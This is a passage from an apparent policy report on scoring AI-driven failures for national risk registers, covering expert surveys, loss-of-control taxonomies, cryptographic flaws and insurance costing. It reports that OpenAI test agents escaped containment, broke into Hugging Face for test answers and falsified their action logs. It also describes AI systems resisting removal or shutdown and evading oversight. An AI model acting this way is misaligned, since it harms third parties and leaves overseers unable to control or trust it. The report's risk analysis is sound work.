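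Defenders can use the same technology. The companies that signed the August letter said AI was already giving them new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much depends on whether a hospital or water company can repair its systems as quickly as an attacker can find flaws in them. A company that can't easily take its equipment out of service is likely to make repairs slowly, even if AI identifies exactly what needs fixing.

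### When agents exceed their instructions

An AI system could also do harm that nobody intended. The best-known case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly in July 2026, and a more capable one it kept for internal research. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

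The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from a database. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". It found no sign of a wider aim and said the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal.

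*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some of them falsified records of their actions. This matters for emergency response because investigators would normally rely on those records to find out what went wrong.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Hugging Face detected the activity, stopped it and rebuilt the affected machines. The known harm was limited, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. OpenAI's own security team had also noticed the activity, though OpenAI later said it could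 have reacted sooner.

The models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and they escaped from an environment that specialists had built to contain them. The incident may be an imperfect preview of a national emergency, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed some of their restraints, which a hospital or power company would have no reason to do. Even so, OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as more models acquire these abilities.

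LawAI describes other cases from 2026. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached.

The Hugging Face incident would have had to cause the loss of an essential service to become a national failure. LawAI points out that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. An agent would do far more damage if it had similar control over a power company's systems, or if it changed software that thousands of organisations then downloaded. Neither happened in this incident, but the access to source code suggests how an agent's mistake at one company could affect many others.

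Governments may not hear about the early stages. OpenAI told EU regulators about the Hugging Face incident but not the one at RubyGems. According to LawAI, California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. An official who relied on those reports might see few warnings before the first serious accident.

### Three degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring instructions to the end of humanity, which makes it hard to put on a risk register. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, divide loss of control into three degrees. They compare events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing), using economic cost as a rough measure of both.

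| Degree | Meaning | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict | Maximum and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

Stix and colleagues took their lower boundary from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment set a minimum economic loss for each kind of event to count as national. The minimum was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyber attacks on data. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure, $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

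The choice affects how an infrastructure failure would be classified. If an AI system damaged a power station and caused $500 million in losses, the losses would exceed the American threshold for a cyber attack on physical infrastructure, even after adjusting for inflation, but the failure would count as a deviation under Apollo's scheme.

To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and 12 with enough detail to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve disruption of critical infrastructure and two engineered pandemics. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

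In "CyberChain Reaction", an example of bounded loss of control, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A risk owner could turn this example into a risk register entry fairly easily because it has a sequence of events, a list of affected services and an end.

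The 12 scenarios would cost from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so even the cheapest is more than 20 times the threshold. A $30 billion loss would also reach the top band for economic cost on the UK scale. None of the 12 describes an event that costs a few billion dollars, as the CrowdStrike outage did. Governments will probably have to write scenarios of that size themselves.

The counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not which outcome is most likely. Extinction is easy to include because its cost is simple to calculate, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart can't separate an expensive event that ends quickly from one that is hard to stop. By cost alone, the CrowdStrike outage would qualify as bounded loss of control, although engineers repaired it in days and no AI was involved.

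The Hugging Face incident would probably count as a deviation, since no reported loss comes near $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues warn that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. The degree of loss of control may depend less on the AI's behaviour than on its surroundings. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability, access and permission that one trigger, such as a harmful goal or a malfunction, could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. An operator can therefore lower the risk by limiting what an AI system is allowed to do, even if nobody can predict how it will behave.

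### When AI exposes a weakness that everyone shares

Cryptography keeps messages and payments private, and it lets a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Banks, hospitals, utilities and governments rely on the same few cryptographic methods. An attacker who could break one of these methods would endanger every organisation that used it, however carefully each had protected its own systems.

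On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods and were there long before AI found them, so an organisation can't remove them by fixing a mistake in its own software. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

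So far, only the first step towards a national failure has happened. For services to fail, a hostile group would have to discover the same weaknesses or steal the findings, and then turn them into a practical attack. It could then try to read private data, forge payments or disguise malicious software as a genuine update. Banks and other operators might have to shut down services they could no longer trust. How much of this is possible depends on which methods are weak and how weak they are, but the companies have not named the methods.

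On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They could both be true if the danger is serious but not yet near. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

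Keeping the details secret gives operators time, but nobody knows how much. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Both companies have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital or water company with less money and older equipment may need longer.

AI has also found weaknesses in newer methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, but just over four months later, the two companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

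The timing may be fortunate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI was becoming good at this work just as the world was choosing new standards, so researchers could discard weak methods before everyone depended on them. His argument holds only if AI doesn't undermine all of the mathematical problems that the new standards could be based on.

### An illustrative worst case: a faulty model update

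The following scenario illustrates the shared-dependence route. It is written as a UK reasonable worst case and is not a forecast. The ten-day recovery is based on the CrowdStrike outage, and the other figures are invented. It leaves out more extreme possibilities, such as an AI system that resists removal.

At 02:00 on a Monday in January, the supplier of an AI model releases a new version. Banks, hospitals, ambulance services, and electricity and water companies across the UK use the model. Most of them bought it as part of other companies' software, and many don't know that the others use it too. The new version misreads some kinds of data, a fault that the supplier's tests missed.

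| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First 6 hours | Banks refuse genuine payments. Ambulance controllers send crews to hospitals that are already full. Each operator treats the problem as its own. |
| 6–24 hours | Operators trace the fault to the model and switch it off. Staff take over by hand but can't keep up. Some areas lose electricity, and water pumps there stop. |
| Days 2–5 | The supplier restores the previous version, and most operators reconnect. Hospitals postpone routine operations. |
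| Days 6–10 | The remaining operators reconnect. |
| Up to 6 weeks | Staff correct the model's bad decisions and clear the backlog of payments and appointments. |

In a hypothetical national failure, about 20 million people can't make or receive some payments for at least a day. Half a million homes lose power for up to 12 hours, and 200,000 of them also lose water. Hospitals postpone 100,000 appointments and operations, and delays in emergency care lead to 150 deaths. The total cost is £3 billion. On the UK risk register's scale, that would be a 3 for deaths and a 4 for economic cost. The overall impact would probably be 4, the same as for the register's "digital resilience failure".

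Responders would need much of what they need in any long outage, including generators, bottled water, cash, paper patient records and a way to reach the public by radio. They would also need extra staff to run control rooms and allocate ambulances by hand, and a decision about which services to reconnect first.

Other needs are more specific to AI. Officials would have to know which operators use the model, including those that bought it as part of another product. Tuncdogan recommends mapping such dependencies and running exercises that simulate the loss of a major digital provider. Responders would need a direct line to the supplier, which might be in another country, and a working copy of the model's previous version. They would also need technical staff to find the bad decisions that operators had already acted on.

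Above all, someone would need the authority to order every operator to switch the model off. The order would help most in the first six hours, but the evidence would still be scattered across dozens of organisations then, and a false alarm would interrupt working services.

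## How likely and how severe do experts think these failures are?

After writing a scenario, a risk owner still needs to score its likelihood and impact. No national AI failure has happened, so there are no past cases to count. The alternative is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements of probability and severity. Three groups have published such judgements since August 2025. Some of their estimates are as high as the UK government's figure for a pandemic, but each group asked about a different size of event, and none of the figures can be used directly in a risk matrix.

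### An Australian survey on British scales

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with long-term risks, surveyed 64 experts on AI threats to Australia, using a method adapted from the UK's national risk assessment. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the study. They assessed five threats:

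- unreliable agent actions, where an AI agent makes mistakes or invents results while pursuing the goal its user set
- unauthorised agent actions, where an agent competently pursues a goal its user never intended, or exceeds its authority
- open-weight misuse, where someone strips the safeguards from a model that anyone can download
- access to dangerous capabilities, where a model helps people without expertise to mount a cyber attack or build a biological or chemical weapon
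- loss of control, where a model copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment, and its developer can no longer control it

*Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by Good Ancestors to the Australian government, explains that the experts judged likelihood and severity separately. They estimated the chance that, within five years, each threat would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia, meaning more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in losses. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

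| Threat | Experts who thought harm likely (55% or more) | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses | Experts who expected over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% |
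| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The threats the experts thought most likely were mostly not the ones they thought most harmful. As a group, they put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20% and of access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50%, according to *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by members of the survey team.

Individual experts' answers varied widely. Nearly one in five thought that harm from loss of control was more likely than not. Just over half thought the harm would be catastrophic, but about a quarter expected fewer than 41 deaths and less than A$200 million in losses.

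The experts agreed much more about the government's readiness. Between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, rated its current measures inadequate. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, so it has an interest in that result.

### Does the comparison with UK risks hold?

The survey team compared its results with the UK assessment because Australia has not published its own. In The Strategist, they described loss of control as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. They also said all five AI threats exceeded traditional security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

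The comparison is seriously flawed because the two likelihoods measure different things. A UK likelihood score is the chance of the worst-case scenario. The Australian figure of 10–20% is the chance of any harm above a low threshold, but the "catastrophic" rating describes a much larger event. Plotting the two together counts every loss of control that kills ten people as if it killed more than a thousand.

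To correct this, an assessor would multiply the 10–20% by the share of such events that reach the worst case. Nobody knows that share, but it makes a large difference:

| Share of harmful loss-of-control events that reach the worst case | Chance of the worst case over five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10–20% | 4 |
| Half | 5–10% | 4 |
| One in ten | 1–2% | 3 |
| One in a hundred | 0.1–0.2% | 1 |

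The comparison with a pandemic therefore works only if a large share of harmful events turn out to be catastrophic. The 54% figure is the share of experts who expected a catastrophe, not the share of events that would be catastrophic. Some experts may have pictured the most dramatic example they could think of, which would be a natural response to the phrase "loss of control".

Loss of control can also be much milder. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped containment, which fits the survey's definition of loss of control. The incident is even closer to Good Ancestors' example of an unauthorised action, in which an agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases. Its known harm was so limited that it may not have reached the survey's threshold.

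A smaller problem is that the UK government scores attacks over two years, while the survey covered five. If the yearly chance is constant, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which lowers the score for access to dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4. If one in ten of those events reached the worst case, the chance of the worst case over two years would be about 2%, which scores 3.

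Most of the labels also differ by one step, although the survey and the UK scale use the same bands for deaths. Nine to 40 deaths is "moderate" in the survey but "limited" on the UK scale, where it scores 2 out of 5. For both kinds of agent failure, fewer than half the experts expected anything worse than "moderate" harm. Ranking those two threats above a serious terrorist attack seems to require comparing the chance of a small harm with the chance of a large one.

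Even if loss of control were scored correctly, its severity would be far from that of a pandemic. The UK's pandemic scenario involves about 840,000 deaths, while the survey's top band starts just above 1,000. The two risks look comparable because both are in the top band and neither scale has a higher one.

The survey is still reasonable evidence that a varied group of specialists expects AI to cause noticeable harm in Australia within five years, but officials can't use it to place a catastrophe on the risk matrix.

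### A larger panel and a higher threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, avoids the mismatch between likelihood and severity by asking 272 experts from 37 countries for a probability at every level of harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

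The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. The experts rated each risk they knew about by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a power failure across several countries or the global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, the experts had to classify an outcome involving several kinds of harm by the most severe one.

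They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The averages for catastrophic harm include these:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
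| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they put only five above 10%, but none below 5%. A catastrophe with a 21.5% chance of happening over five years would be in the same cell of the UK risk matrix as a pandemic.

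These estimates are high, and the question format may have inflated them. An expert with no idea what would happen might have divided the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the study's highest average of 21.5%. The experts gave different risks different scores and explained their reasons, so they were not necessarily guessing, but asking them first whether there would be a catastrophe at all might have produced lower figures.

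The averages are means, so a minority of experts with very high estimates can raise them. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely the extremes are. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief and caution against reading them as real-world frequencies.

The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and one can't be calculated from the separate estimates because the risks overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent.

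The threshold is also a problem for a national register. The experts were considering harm anywhere in the world, and a disaster that kills a million people might kill few or none in a particular country. Many national emergencies would also fall below the study's top level, "catastrophic". The UK's highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, which the study classes as "severe", along with a nationwide internet blackout or a loss of power in several cities. The CrowdStrike outage would be severe by cost. Officials would learn more from the probabilities for severe harm than from the figures for catastrophic harm that drew attention to the study.

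Several of the 24 risks, such as inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power, develop over years rather than happening as events, and the UK would treat them as chronic. The risks most relevant to an acute AI failure are weapons and cyber attacks, dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals, and systems that are too unreliable for the work people give them.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action to reduce it. National risk assessments work somewhat differently. For example, a pandemic already has comparable scores on the UK matrix, and the government responds by preparing for one.

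The Australian and MIT studies aren't fully independent, either. Greg Sadler, lead author of the Good Ancestors report, also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's co-authors served on its panel. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Good Ancestors report. The studies' agreement that the risks are high is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected studies would be.

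### What forecasters expect

A third group includes "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys them along with AI experts and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the institute's latest survey on AI disasters, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

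The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or US$100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the median member of the public put it at 35%.

The institute also asked when such an event would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the 25% by the median chance that the event happens at all gives a rough chance of 16–18% by 2031, which would score 4 for likelihood on the UK scale. The impact score would start lower, because 50 deaths scores only 3 and the event could happen in any country.

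Both groups most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyber attacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The causes the forecasters named most often are fairly ordinary kinds of failure that emergency planners already deal with.

Estimates for a global catastrophe were far lower. The institute defined this as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

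| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. A government can use this to decide which of the two futures the evidence supports and change its estimate as AI develops. The forecasters reasoned that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. Some thought a smaller disaster would come first and prompt governments to act before anything on this scale could happen.

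### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest scientific review, gives no probability for loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content.

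The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems might escape human control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. It cautioned that expert opinion on the likelihood varies widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some models could already tell when they were being tested, which makes it harder to find dangerous abilities before release.

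That assessment predates the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced, within a few weeks of each other, serious failures to contain AI agents, as LawAI recounts. These incidents show that smaller losses of control have happened, but they don't contradict the February conclusion, because people regained control.

Methods for measuring the risk are still at an early stage. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading in its list of research topics.

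### Can experts estimate this at all?

A sceptic could accept that all these results accurately record what people believe and still give them no weight. Without past cases to provide a base rate, an expert's estimate of 10% may be little more than intuition.

Governments already accept this problem for other risks. The UK scores terrorist attacks by judgement, including kinds that have never happened there. Its likelihood bands are wide enough that an assessor who can't choose between 6% and 20% can still give a score of 4.

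The reply has limits, because analysts who study terrorism have decades of plots and attacks to learn from, while AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Skill at forecasting the next few years also may not carry over to longer periods. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute says it still has to find out how accuracy over the two timescales is related. This matters less for the UK's register, which looks only two or five years ahead, than for a forecast to 2100.

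#### Who answers the surveys

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others volunteered. Everyone rated only the risks in their own field, which may have especially concerned them. The researchers acknowledge both problems and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

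*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the 0.12% estimated by the sceptical group, who were mainly superforecasters.

A much larger survey also suggests that the most worried experts aren't typical. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted partly to see whether the public debate reflected their views. An open question asked what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that an existential threat is not their main concern. But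 these answers don't show how likely researchers think a particular failure is. A researcher could worry most about misinformation and still think there was a 5% chance of a major infrastructure failure.

The 2026 forecasts are the best evidence against the charge of self-selection. Superforecasters, whom the institute chooses for their accuracy, thought an AI event with 50 deaths or US$100 billion in damage slightly more likely than the AI experts did. The two groups are close on events of the size that a national register covers, and their deep disagreement seems to be about extinction.

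#### What counts as harm

Two groups of experts gave similar probabilities for events of very different severity. Good Ancestors' experts estimated a 10–20% chance over five years of a harmful loss of control that kills at least about ten people in one country. The Delphi panel estimated about a 17% chance over five years of AI pursuing its own goals and causing a catastrophe that kills at least a million people worldwide. The much higher death threshold should make the second event far less likely, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

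The difference in meaning may partly explain this. The Delphi experts could also count financial loss or damage to democracy toward their threshold, and they considered the whole world. The two panels also had different members. Still, some experts seem to respond more to the name of a risk than to the amount of harm in the question.

It is also unclear whether the harm comes from one event or builds up over a year. Australians for AI Safety describes the harm from dangerous capabilities as 200–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in losses per year, but an entry in a risk register must describe a single emergency. The Forecasting Research Institute starts its forecasts from the nearly US$21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Those losses came from a great many separate crimes, which no emergency service could have responded to as one event.

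Governments can fix most of this by giving experts one written scenario, such as a faulty model update that disrupts banks and hospitals for ten days, and asking how likely it is in their own country. The UK already assesses its other risks this way.

#### How quickly the answers age

AI may change faster than researchers can survey experts about it. The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, seven months before the study came out. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey about a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The institute's forecasters had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already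 out, but it was close to what many of the forecasters had expected to take years.

Frequent surveys and separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress would help more than a larger panel. In an earlier round of the same project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

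### Asking insurers to cost a disaster

Insurers could provide a different kind of estimate. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already asks them to do for terrorist attacks.

The existing exercise grew out of the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 the US created a programme to share the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year the Treasury now writes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers calculate what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

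In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the exact location of the crash and the types of building affected, and tells insurers to assume that cloud services return within a week. Each insurer uses its own policies to estimate its losses, including property damage and disability claims, then calculates how much it would pay and how much the government would pay. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses totalled more than US$240 billion.

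An AI version could use the faulty model update in the same way. The government would specify which services fail and for how long, and insurers would estimate the cost from the businesses they cover. This would be much better than asking an AI researcher to guess whether the loss would be A$2 billion or A$20 billion, because insurers have the data, the staff and a financial reason to estimate it accurately. The terrorism programme costs only US$4–7 million a year to run.

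Carpenter and colleagues argue that many effects of AI disasters would be familiar, in response to the objection that such disasters could be too varied, and spread too far, for one scenario to capture. For example, an insurer can estimate the cost of a cloud outage whether or not AI caused it. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001, and that a market for terrorism insurance now exists across the United States. They expect the exercise to restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible scenarios.

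But insurers are moving away from AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies. Insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. The proposed exercise would supply data only on the size of losses. A terrorism scenario begins with the attack already under way, and insurers estimate its cost but not its likelihood.

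Insured losses are also only part of the harm, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Insurance claims would largely exclude the effects of delayed ambulances and lost public trust. A risk owner could use insurers' figures to check the economic part of an impact score, but would need health and emergency specialists to assess the rest.

### When is a scenario credible?

Before scoring a scenario, a government has to decide whether it is credible enough to assess. The surveys don't settle this, because a high percentage for a vague threat doesn't make any particular event plausible. Four tests would help:

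| Test | Question for the risk owner | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Can specialists describe each step from the first fault to the loss of services? | Engineering analysis, exercises |
| Partial precedents | Have the main steps happened separately, with or without AI? | Outages, attacks, containment failures |
| Present capability | Can AI systems that exist now do what the scenario requires? | Test results, incident reports |
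| Exposed services | Do enough essential services depend on the system, or remain open to the attack? | Surveys of operators and suppliers |

A faulty model update scores well on the first three criteria. The mechanism is the same as in the CrowdStrike outage, several AI services have already failed together because of a shared supplier, and a model doesn't need any advanced ability to give wrong answers. But nobody has established how many British hospitals, banks and utilities rely on the same model.

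An AI-assisted attack on several water companies has a plausible mechanism and partial precedents, but a risk owner would still want evidence that AI can disrupt the equipment itself and that enough companies share the same weakness.

Human extinction through loss of control fails at least two of the tests. It has no close precedent, and the International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities. A government may still have good reason to study it, given what is at stake, but an official would struggle to defend any score for it over the next five years. A score would be much easier to defend for a smaller loss of control, such as one in which an agent disables a hospital network and people regain control after a week.

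Exposure is the test that governments know least about, though assessing it requires no forecast of how AI will develop. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI risks and how well it could cope and adapt. The Delphi experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors and placed information, finance and national security among the most vulnerable. But the researchers grouped utilities with shops, transport and warehouses, so there is no separate figure for electricity or water. A government could fill that gap by asking electricity and water companies how much they rely on AI.

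## Should AI be a separate entry or a factor in existing risks?

Once officials accept that an AI scenario is credible, they have to decide whether to treat AI as a factor that raises the scores of existing risks, such as cyber and biological attacks, or to give AI failures their own entries in the register. Treating AI as a factor works for most scenarios, including an outage at an AI company and a cyber attack that uses AI. It works badly for an AI agent that keeps acting after people try to stop it, because existing plans aren't designed to end that kind of emergency.

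Banks and other financial firms face the same choice in their own risk lists. AI entered the trade publication Risk.net's annual poll of operational risks in fifth place for 2026. *Top 10 op risks*, an article about the poll, reports that firms disagreed over whether AI was a risk in itself or a driver of other risks.

### Why AI may not need its own entry

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI often makes familiar disasters faster, larger or more likely. After holding roundtables for 18 months on AI and nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, the organisation concluded that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

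*Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report from that project, explains how this happens with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. AI can raise all three for the same risk. In a cyber attack, it can give the attacker more skill, add complicated software in which flaws go unnoticed, and leave defenders less time to respond. Because the terms are multiplied, the risk would more than triple if AI made each of them 50% worse.

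A single AI entry would not show which existing risks AI had increased. The UK requires risk owners to show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which gives the job to people who can judge those effects. For example, the owner of the biological attack risk should know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and can ask whether AI makes them easier. A general AI team would have to learn this kind of detail for dozens of risks.

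Owners would have to repeat this work often. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about 28-fold over the two-year period for which the government scores an attack.

A separate entry could also lead to double counting. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The register already has entries for cyber attacks. If it also had one for "AI-enabled attacks", the owners of both entries could include this attack in their estimates, and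 the register would overstate the total risk. A biological weapon designed with AI raises the same problem.

Even when AI makes a different response to an existing risk necessary, the owner of that risk can often make the change. A research centre at the Alan Turing Institute has warned that people use AI after terrorist attacks to spread disinformation and incite violence, and it wants a crisis strategy specific to AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). But the disinformation follows the attack, so police and officials could prepare for it within their plans for terrorism.

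The last argument for treating AI as a factor comes from common-consequence planning, which prepares for the consequences that different emergencies share. A hospital's generator, for example, is useful whatever cut the power. In an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, the government says it wants "flexible, generic capabilities" for these shared consequences. If those capabilities work, officials gain little by writing a new scenario for every possible cause.

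### What existing entries miss

The think tank's formula also shows the limits of treating AI as a factor in existing risks. The Federation of American Scientists describes a scenario in which weak oversight of powerful AI systems leads to a loss of control, and the systems themselves become the threat. AI would then not be helping a terrorist or a hostile state, so officials could not account for it by raising the score of an existing entry for an attacker.

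#### Finding an owner

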